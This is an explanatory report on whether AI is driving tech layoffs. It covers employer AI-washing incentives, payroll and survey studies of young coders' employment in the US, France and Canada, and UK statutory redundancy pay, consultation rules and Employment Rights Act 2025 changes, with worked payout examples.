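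Employers may also have legal reasons not to cite AI. The New York governor's proposal would require employers that laid people off because of AI to give them access to training programmes, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, an article from an association of human resources professionals. A bill in the New York State Senate would write the disclosure itself into law. Even before any such requirement applies, a company's lawyers may prefer to leave the box about AI blank because a union or a court could use the answer later.

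Montefiore had such a reason, because its new contract with the nurses' union required it to meet union leaders if AI was replacing workers. When the hospital disputed that AI was replacing workers, it was also disputing that the requirement applied. It may have been right about the software, but its denial is no more reliable as evidence than an executive's boast to shareholders.

Given these incentives, the same company could engage in AI washing in its announcements and leave AI out of its legal notices. Andy Challenger expects employers to become more careful as regulation develops. That would make the number of AI-attributed cuts harder to interpret, because a fall might reflect legal advice more than any change in what AI does.

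A specific description of the work affected is a better guide to AI's role in layoffs than a mention of AI. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, advises employers to start with a defined problem and measure whether AI solves it better than the existing method. The same test is useful for layoffs. Salesforce cut jobs in customer support, work that companies can measure before and after introducing AI. The home services company Angi attributed 350 cuts to "AI-driven efficiency improvements", a phrase that does not identify any task.

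The most direct check would be to compare what a company told investors about a layoff with what it wrote on its New York notice. If it told investors that AI now did the work but left the box on the notice empty, one of the two statements would be hard to defend.

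## Employment studies and surveys: whether AI is replacing tech workers

To measure AI's effect on jobs without relying on what employers say, economists track hiring, employment and departures in payroll records, household surveys and online career profiles. Several studies find that employers have hired fewer young people for work that AI can do, including software development. There is much less evidence that people already in such jobs are losing them more often.

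### How the studies rank jobs

Most of the studies start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks and skills of each occupation. Researchers rate how much a language model could take over or speed up each task, combine the ratings into a score for the occupation, and sort occupations from least to most exposed to AI. They then compare employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another kind of score uses data on how people actually use AI, such as the AI company Anthropic's index of the tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude.

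Both scores are assigned to occupations, so a bookkeeper whose firm has never bought AI software counts as just as exposed as one whose firm uses it all day. Exposed jobs also tend to need more education and to be easier to do from home, so employment in them could lag for reasons unrelated to AI. A Brookings review of this research therefore describes it as showing how employment trends correlate with exposure.

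If AI is replacing workers anywhere, it should show up first in software work, because programmers took up AI early and heavily. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of the US workforce but accounted for more than a third of queries to Claude, nearly all of them about programming. Claude may attract unusually many programmers, since only 4.2% of ChatGPT prompts concerned programming. But the two kinds of exposure score, which often disagree about other occupations, both rank coders among the most exposed. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) also chose software engineering as the profession where AI's capabilities are furthest along.

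### Young workers in the most exposed jobs

The best-known study is Stanford University's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations.

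The 19% figure is the gap between the more exposed jobs and the rest, not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others at the end, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs, such as cleaning and manual labour.

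The gap for young workers had widened from 15% a year earlier, but older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude users mostly hand over whole tasks, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. One possible explanation is that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a new graduate offers, more easily than judgement gained from experience. If so, a senior engineer with an AI tool might do work that a company would once have given to a junior.

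The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records. Changes in the Census Bureau's survey weighting explain part of the difference. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points, and differed mainly in education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore more reliable for the industries that include most tech companies than for the economy as a whole.

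ADP's clients also tend to be large. If young programmers who once joined big companies now join start-ups, the study would show a drop in their employment even if just as many of them had jobs.

### Software developers in the United States and France

Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied coders of all ages using a monthly government household survey. They counted everyone in an occupation where programming is an important skill, a group that makes up about 3.7% of US workers, according to The Decoder. The number of coders was still growing, but its annual growth rate was about 3 percentage points lower than before ChatGPT.

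To separate the effect of AI from industry trends, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. If a bank's total staff falls by 5%, for example, a 5% fall in its coders reflects the bank's overall decline, while a larger fall suggests a change specific to coders. Industry trends explained some of the slowdown, but a substantial part was specific to coding.

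AI could explain that part, but so could the end of the pandemic hiring boom. If banks, shops and software firms all hired too many developers in 2021 and then stopped, coders would have become a smaller share of staff in every industry even without AI.

Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reported a stronger sign of AI's influence. In both France and the United States, employment in the computer programming industry had started to fall over the previous two years, while the industry's value added (its output minus the goods and services it buys) was rising. Weak demand would normally reduce both. The fall in employment appeared to affect mostly young people entering the industry. This is compatible with Crane and Soto's finding that coder employment kept growing, because they count coders in every industry, while Insee counts everyone who works in the programming industry.

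AI could make developers more productive without reducing their number. If it lets each developer produce 50% more software, a company needs a third fewer developers for the same output. But if software becomes cheaper or better and customers want 50% more of it, the company needs as many developers as before, and any further growth in demand creates jobs. TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, argues that earlier gains in software productivity increased the number of developers in this way. Crane and Soto think such growth in demand is more likely in the long run, because companies need time to develop new products. It could therefore follow a few years of weak hiring.

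### Companies that bought an AI coding assistant

A more direct test is to compare companies that use AI with companies that don't. AI World describes a 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum that did this for 285,000 firms, defining adopters as those that advertised for people to integrate AI. Junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. The slowdown began only weeks after ChatGPT's release, which seems early for AI to have changed staffing at many companies. The adopters may have included many tech firms that were cutting back anyway after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

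Raymond and Dillon (2026) avoided this problem in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They tracked 5,425 large firms from January 2021 to June 2025, all of which already used GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing software projects. In January 2023, GitHub launched a version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, for large companies. Firms that bought it ended up with about 1.8% more software engineers. A simple comparison would therefore have suggested that Copilot created jobs, but these firms' engineering staff had already been growing before they bought it.

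Instead they used the date on which each firm's existing GitHub contract came up for review. These dates were set before the version of Copilot for large companies went on sale, so they should be unrelated to a firm's hiring plans. A review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, and it raised the share of firms using the tool a year later by 19.3 percentage points. Technical hiring also fell after a review. The estimated effect, −0.087 on a logarithmic scale, is an average over all the firms, but only about one in five bought Copilot because of the review. Dividing −0.087 by 0.193 gives an effect of −0.45 for those firms, which corresponds to a 36% fall in technical hiring.

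Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, while hiring of junior systems and infrastructure staff, who do less coding, did not change. This difference fits the effect of a coding tool better than general budget pressure. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in the rate at which technical staff left.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI itself reduced tech hiring, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The estimate also depends on the review having affected hiring only through Copilot. If managers also used the review to reconsider the size of their development teams, some of the fall would have another cause. The staffing data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people who lose their jobs may be slow to update. The study ends before the large layoffs of 2026, so it cannot rule out that companies later began to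 dismiss developers too.

### A different pattern in Canada

Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Separations include resignations as well as layoffs. The agency compared labour force survey data for the six months to August 2026 with data for the six months before November 2022.

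The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI, from 4% to 3.3%, than in jobs where AI could more easily replace workers, where it fell from 3.2% to 3%. This is the reverse of the Stanford result. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew up to December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI.

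Age may explain some of the conflict. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in jobs with low exposure to AI, such as those in shops and restaurants. Their difficulties would lower the hiring rate for low-exposure jobs, and data for the wider age group could hide a real effect of AI on graduates aged 22 to 25.

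Coding-intensive jobs in Canada are closer to the American pattern. Their hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, a drop of about a quarter. But the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so most of the fall from the peak came before ChatGPT. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, told CityNews that people often mistake firms "simply adjusting their workforce" for an effect of AI.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, offshoring and tax

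Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such alternatives by adding them to their calculation one at a time. If rising interest rates were the cause, for example, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs should shrink once the calculation accounts for each occupation's sensitivity to them. The table shows the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms that ADP had served since 2018. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

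| What the calculation allows for | Gap between most and least exposed fifths, in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
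| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. The timing is stronger evidence, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

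Allowing for education makes much more difference. It halves the gap, and the plausible range then includes zero. This is hard to interpret because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If AI replaces what people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. If graduates have struggled for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller gap is the better estimate.

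Over-hiring explains part of the fall but probably not all of it. Employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then returned to its starting level by November 2022. A correction for over-hiring should have ended there, but the relative decline continued for more than three years, to about 17 points below the 2018–2019 level.

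Offshoring is harder to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which companies could not easily move abroad. But software developers can work from anywhere, so the result leaves open whether companies replaced some junior American developers with cheaper ones in other countries.

The tax explanation is based on a rule that took effect in 2022 and stopped companies from deducting the full cost of research and development, including software development, in the year they spent the money. A start-up that earned $1 million and paid its developers $1 million could owe tax on a profit it did not have. The Stanford results barely change without technology firms or computer occupations, so the tax rule cannot explain the gap among young workers generally. Congress also restored the immediate deduction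 for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap was still widening a year later.

Results that exclude the tech sector show that something happened to young workers in AI-exposed jobs elsewhere, such as customer service. They can't show why tech companies in particular hired fewer people. Those companies had the largest pandemic boom, the most exposure to the tax change, the work that was easiest to move abroad and the earliest use of AI. Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell most sharply in the states where people use Claude most, but AI may not explain this, because tech companies may also have over-hired most in those states. For software jobs, the Copilot study is more persuasive because it compares similar firms that got the same tool at different times.

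### How hiring can fall without any layoffs

Suppose that Norbury Systems, the invented company, has 1,000 technical staff. Each year 100 of them resign or retire, and Norbury hires 100 replacements. In the year after it buys a coding assistant, it hires 36% fewer people, or 64, and its technical staff shrinks to 964 without any layoffs. The 36 people it would have hired don't know they missed out on a job. Norbury files no WARN notice and makes no announcement, and Layoffs.fyi has nothing to list.

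If about 160 million Americans have jobs and 3.7% of them are coders, the country has about 6 million coders. Growth that is 3 percentage points slower would then mean about 180,000 fewer coders added each year, roughly equal to the total job cuts that US technology employers announced from January to November 2026. Not all of the slowdown is due to AI, and some of the people who would have become coders will have found other work, but no layoff tracker would have recorded any of the slowdown.

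The Stanford payroll records also show that the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed jobs came from hiring. Separation rates have fallen since 2022, and for young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. If companies had been dismissing young people to replace them with AI, separations should have risen in the exposed jobs relative to the others.

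Canadian research also points to weak hiring more than job losses, though its findings on AI's role differ. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work since 2019, but that exposed workers have not left or lost jobs noticeably more often than others. Royer and Tapp attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring.

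Unemployment rates by occupation can also miss an effect of AI, because statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer, for example, doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. This weakens the evidence against an effect of AI in figures from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Since 2022, unemployment in the United States has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the jobs most exposed to AI and 0.85 in the least exposed.

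### What companies have seen from AI and what they expect

Company surveys can help show whether managers are acting on what AI has done or what they hope it will do. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, surveyed about 7,000 French firms with 20 or more employees between 25 February and 3 April 2026. Two thirds used generative AI. Of those, only 31% had seen productivity gains, and 38% of firms named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to using AI more.

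Over the next three years, the firms expected much larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. Most firms using AI that cut jobs because of it in early 2026 would therefore have been acting on a forecast, although the published results do not link the survey answers to actual layoffs. The survey also covers manufacturers and builders, and software companies may well have seen gains sooner.

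Genre and Parpais report that the firms did not expect to lower their prices much. That weakens one part of the case that AI will create more jobs than it removes, since lower prices are one way higher productivity increases demand. Better or new products could still increase demand.

Almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI said it had not affected their number of employees, according to Statistics Canada figures cited in *AI on the Horizon*, by the Canadian research organisation Signal49. In its own research, Signal49 found that employers were more likely to reduce junior roles because of AI. Both findings can be true, because a firm can replace a junior post with a senior one and keep the same number of staff.

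### AI-attributed layoffs beside the studies

US employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, yet the studies find no matching rise in separations. This is partly because those cuts total less than a tenth of the layoffs and discharges in one ordinary month. Even if every employer was telling the truth about AI, the effect on the overall separation rate would be too small to notice.

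The ADP records end in June 2026, when many people whose employers announced cuts in April and May would still have been working out their notice.

The company announcements and the studies conflict more seriously over who is affected. Companies such as Meta and Oracle laid off many experienced employees. The studies find that experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI have done about as well as other workers their age, and that the losses fall on people who were never hired. An employer that blames AI for dismissing senior engineers is therefore describing something rare in the data, and announcements seldom mention the drop in hiring that economists can measure. This gives some support to the suspicion of AI washing, but it doesn't settle any single case, because a few large companies could differ from the average.

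According to DG Trésor, the French Treasury, the first layoffs attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT, two of the most exposed industries. It adds that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because few firms have adopted AI widely.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues that used California unemployment claims and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Claims are better than headcounts for measuring layoffs because people who resign usually cannot claim benefits. California also has an unusually large technology industry, so layoffs too few to show up in national figures could be visible there.

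## Law and pay data: redundancy payouts for tech workers in the United Kingdom

UK law sets the same minimum payment for redundancy (dismissal because the job is no longer needed) whether the employer blames AI, overhiring or poor sales. British staff can lose their jobs in the same global layoffs as colleagues in California or Texas, but US federal law requires no severance. The UK minimum is still small for most tech workers because the calculation ignores any pay above £751 a week.

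### What the employer owes

To qualify for statutory redundancy pay, a worker must legally be an employee and have two years' continuous service, according to *Redundancy pay*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. Agency workers, casual workers and people on zero-hours contracts usually lack employee status, as do the self-employed contractors that the tech industry uses in large numbers.

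The employer pays half a week's pay for each full year of service before the age of 22, one week's pay for each year from 22 to 40, and one and a half weeks' pay for each year from 41. Only the last 20 years count. These are counted back from the date of dismissal, according to GOV.UK's *Making staff redundant*. Citizens Advice's *Check how much redundancy pay you can get* explains that the higher rates apply only to full years after the 22nd or 41st birthday. A year that includes the 41st birthday therefore earns one week's pay.

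The cap rose from £719 to £751 on 6 April 2026. The maximum payment rose from £21,570 to £22,530, according to *Key Compensation Limits*, a table from the law firm DWF. Someone who lost a job in the first three months of the year therefore gets slightly less than someone of the same age and service who lost one in May. The maximum requires 20 full years of service after the age of 41, so nobody under 61 can receive it.

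A cap of £751 a week equals a salary of £39,052 a year. A pay rise or contractual bonus does not increase the statutory payment for anyone who earns more than that.

The legal minimum notice is one week for service of between one month and two years, then one week for each year of service, up to 12 weeks, according to GOV.UK's *Redundancy*. A contract can give more. The employer either keeps the employee on the payroll during the notice period or pays the same amount at once, which is called payment in lieu of notice. Notice pay is based on what the employee actually earned, without the £751 cap used for redundancy pay. The employer must also pay for any holiday the employee has earned but not taken.

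Payment in lieu of notice can also affect the redundancy payment, because the employer has to add the statutory notice period to the length of service. An engineer who gets a week's pay in lieu and whose job ends three days before their second anniversary would therefore reach two years and qualify.

An employee can lose the right to redundancy pay by unreasonably refusing a suitable alternative job with the same employer. Anyone who accepts one gets a four-week trial. They keep the right to redundancy pay if the job proves unsuitable and they give notice during the trial. If a start-up becomes insolvent, its employees can apply to the government's Redundancy Payments Service for redundancy pay.

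The first £30,000 of redundancy pay is tax-free. Since the statutory maximum is well below that, the limit matters only to people whose employers pay more than the law requires. Employees pay tax on notice pay and holiday pay as on ordinary wages.

### Two worked examples

The first example is a 29-year-old developer who earns £65,000 and has worked for the company for three years. All three years fall between the ages of 22 and 40, so each counts for one week's pay. The payment is 3 × £751 = £2,253.

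The second is a 45-year-old engineering manager with 12 years' service and a salary of £91,000. The manager gets 1.5 weeks' pay for each of the four full years after turning 41, counting back from the dismissal, and one week's pay for each of the other eight. The total is 6 + 8 = 14 weeks' pay, or 14 × £751 = £10,514.

The table assumes that both receive the legal minimum notice and have five days of unused holiday.

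| | Developer, 29 | Manager, 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weekly pay | £1,250 | £1,750 |
| Weeks of redundancy pay | 3 | 14 |
| Statutory redundancy pay | £2,253 | £10,514 |
| Notice pay | £3,750 | £21,000 |
| Holiday pay | £1,250 | £1,750 |
| Total before tax | £7,253 | £33,264 |

The developer's redundancy pay is 3.5% of a year's salary, or about nine working days' pay. The manager's is 11.6%, or six weeks' pay. Without the cap, the developer would receive £3,750 and the manager £24,500, so the cap cuts their payments by 40% and 57% respectively. The loss grows with salary, which is why the statutory scheme replaces so little of a senior engineer's income.

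Both would get more from notice pay than from redundancy pay. If the developer's contract gave three months' notice instead of three weeks, the notice pay would be £16,250, about seven times the redundancy payment. The notice clause in a tech worker's contract is probably the first thing to check when estimating a payout.

None of the manager's redundancy pay is taxable, even though the total of £33,264 is above the £30,000 tax-free limit. Only the £10,514 of redundancy pay counts towards that limit. The remaining £22,750 is notice and holiday pay, which is taxable anyway.

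### Collective consultation

Before making anyone redundant, an employer should discuss the reasons and alternatives with the people affected. Stricter rules apply if the employer proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, according to Acas' *When you must consult*. An establishment can be the whole organisation or a distinct part of it, such as a site that manages its own workforce.

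The employer must then consult a recognised trade union or, if there isn't one, elected staff representatives. They must discuss how to avoid redundancies, reduce their number and soften their effects, for example through retraining. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect for 20 to 99 redundancies, or at least 45 days before for 100 or more. The employer must also notify the Redundancy Payments Service within the same time limits and can face an unlimited fine if it doesn't, according to *Making staff redundant*.

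People who volunteer for redundancy count towards the total that triggers collective consultation. If an employer proposes 22 redundancies and six people volunteer, it still has to consult collectively, even though only 16 compulsory redundancies remain. People the employer plans to move to other jobs also count, so the number in a consultation can be higher than the number who eventually leave.

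The threshold of 20 is lower than the 50 that usually triggers a WARN notice in the United States, but employers can still stay below it. An employer that dismisses 15 people at a site every four months never reaches 20 within 90 days. Acas warns employers against staggering redundancies to avoid consultation, because employees can claim compensation if an employment tribunal, which hears workplace disputes, finds that this happened.

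That compensation is called a protective award. Since 6 April 2026 the maximum has been 180 days' pay, double the previous 90, according to *Your Redundancy Protections*, a government guide. The £751 cap does not apply. At the maximum, the developer would receive about £32,100, about 14 times the statutory redundancy payment, and the manager would receive £45,000. An employer that skips consultation to save a few weeks' wages could therefore pay far more than the redundancies would have cost, though a tribunal can award less than the maximum.

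### The Employment Rights Act 2025

The higher protective award is one of several changes to redundancy and dismissal that the Employment Rights Act 2025 introduces in stages. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade last updated the timetable on 22 October in *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026). The April 2027 date in the table comes from *Employment Rights Act Timeline* (2026), a summary of that update in the trade magazine The Global Recruiter. The changes to redundancy consultation apply in England, Scotland and Wales but not in Northern Ireland.

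| Date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2026 | Protective award of up to 90 days' pay | Up to 180 days' pay |
| 1 October 2026 | Three months to bring most tribunal claims | Six months |
| 1 January 2027 | Two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal | Six months' service |
| 1 January 2027 | Compensation for unfair dismissal has an upper limit | No upper limit |
| April 2027 | Collective consultation depends on redundancies at one establishment | A threshold for the whole organisation also applies |

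The longer time limit applies to events on or after 1 October, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), a trade union notice. It does not affect claims for statutory redundancy pay, which already had a six-month limit.

The change in January matters more to recent hires. A developer with 18 months' service who loses their job in February 2027 will be able to claim unfair dismissal if, for example, the employer chose people for redundancy unfairly or failed to offer a suitable vacancy. They will still get no statutory redundancy pay, because the two-year requirement for it is not changing, as Brightmine's *Redundancy payments* confirms.

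Well-paid staff also gain from the removal of the limit on compensation, which is currently £123,543 or a year's pay, whichever is lower. For the manager in the example, the limit is £91,000, however long it takes to find another job. From January, a tribunal can base the award on the full financial loss. Employers may become more willing to offer generous packages in return for a promise not to sue, but it is too early to have evidence of that.

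The April 2027 change will extend collective consultation to more redundancies at large employers with many sites. The UK government's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) described cases in which thousands of employees missed out on consultation because their employer spread the redundancies across many workplaces. One proposal would set the new threshold at 250 redundancies for organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, 500 for those with 2,500 to 9,999, and 750 for larger ones, according to the law firm Blake Morgan.

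If a software company with 6,000 employees plans 18 redundancies at each of 30 offices, 540 in all, and each office is a separate establishment, the present rules do not require collective consultation. The proposed tiers would require it, because the threshold for a company of that size would be 500. A company with 12,000 employees could make the same cuts without collective consultation, because its threshold would be 750. The reform would therefore help staff least at the largest companies, unless those companies make very large cuts or concentrate them at one site.

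### Packages above the minimum

An employer can pay more than the statutory amount or offer redundancy pay to people with less than two years' service. Some employers have a more generous scheme in their contracts, and others offer better terms to volunteers to avoid compulsory redundancies, according to the consumer organisation Which? (2026). An employee may also negotiate a larger sum, usually in a settlement agreement in which they give up the right to bring claims against the employer.

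An employee can enforce a redundancy package that is part of their contract, but an employer can usually change or withdraw a discretionary offer until the employee accepts it. An employment tribunal can award at most £25,000 for breach of contract, so someone owed more under their contract may have to go to an ordinary court for the full amount.

The deadline for a contractual claim is less clear. Acas gives it as three months less a day, which appears to be the old limit. Blake Morgan says the increase to six months covers tribunal claims generally, with contract claims in Scotland following on 9 November 2026. Anyone with a contractual claim would be safest acting within the shorter limit.

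Some employers use the statutory cap on weekly pay in their own formulas, so the wording of a package can matter as much as the number of weeks. If the manager's company offered three weeks' pay for each of the 12 years, the package would be worth £63,000 at full pay but £27,036 at the capped rate of £751 a week.

Large tech companies can pay far more than the British minimum. Meta's formula for US staff, for example, is 16 weeks' base pay plus two weeks for each year of service. On the British salaries in the examples, the developer would get 22 weeks' pay, or £27,500, which is about 12 times the statutory amount. The manager would get 40 weeks' pay, or £70,000, which is nearly seven times the statutory amount. The developer's payment would be tax-free, while the manager would owe tax on £40,000. Both employees are invented and the formula is for US staff, so these figures are not evidence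 of what Meta paid in Britain.

Microsoft made the most prominent redundancy offer to UK tech staff in late 2026. In October it invited about 60,000 of its 223,000 employees to leave voluntarily, while planning to spend up to $175 billion on AI infrastructure that year (The Irish Times, *Microsoft offers redundancy to 60,000 of its 223,000 staff*, 2026). The offer covers employees in the United States, the UK, Canada and India, and the package matches Microsoft's standard severance (Stan, *Microsoft buyouts*, 2026). UK staff in finance, human resources and Xbox are among those eligible (Ingham, *Microsoft offers voluntary redundancy to up to 60,000 staff*, 2026).

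The 60,000 figure is the number of people who can apply, not the number of jobs Microsoft expects to cut. If the package only matches standard severance, volunteers gain little over colleagues laid off later on the same terms. The offer will appeal most to people who already wanted to leave or who expect later terms to be worse. UK employees also need to know whether Microsoft will treat their departure as a redundancy. Statutory redundancy pay requires a dismissal, so someone who simply agrees to leave may not qualify. That matters less if the package already exceeds the statutory amount.

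Microsoft's UK staff have until 9 December to decide on its exit offer, and those who accept will leave on 31 December, according to Ingham's *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (2026). New rules on unfair dismissal take effect the next day. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the offer covers four countries and the end of the year is a natural leaving date. It would make little difference to most volunteers anyway, because people who agree to leave rarely have grounds to claim unfair dismissal. The new rules could matter significantly for colleagues who stay and lose their jobs in 2027.
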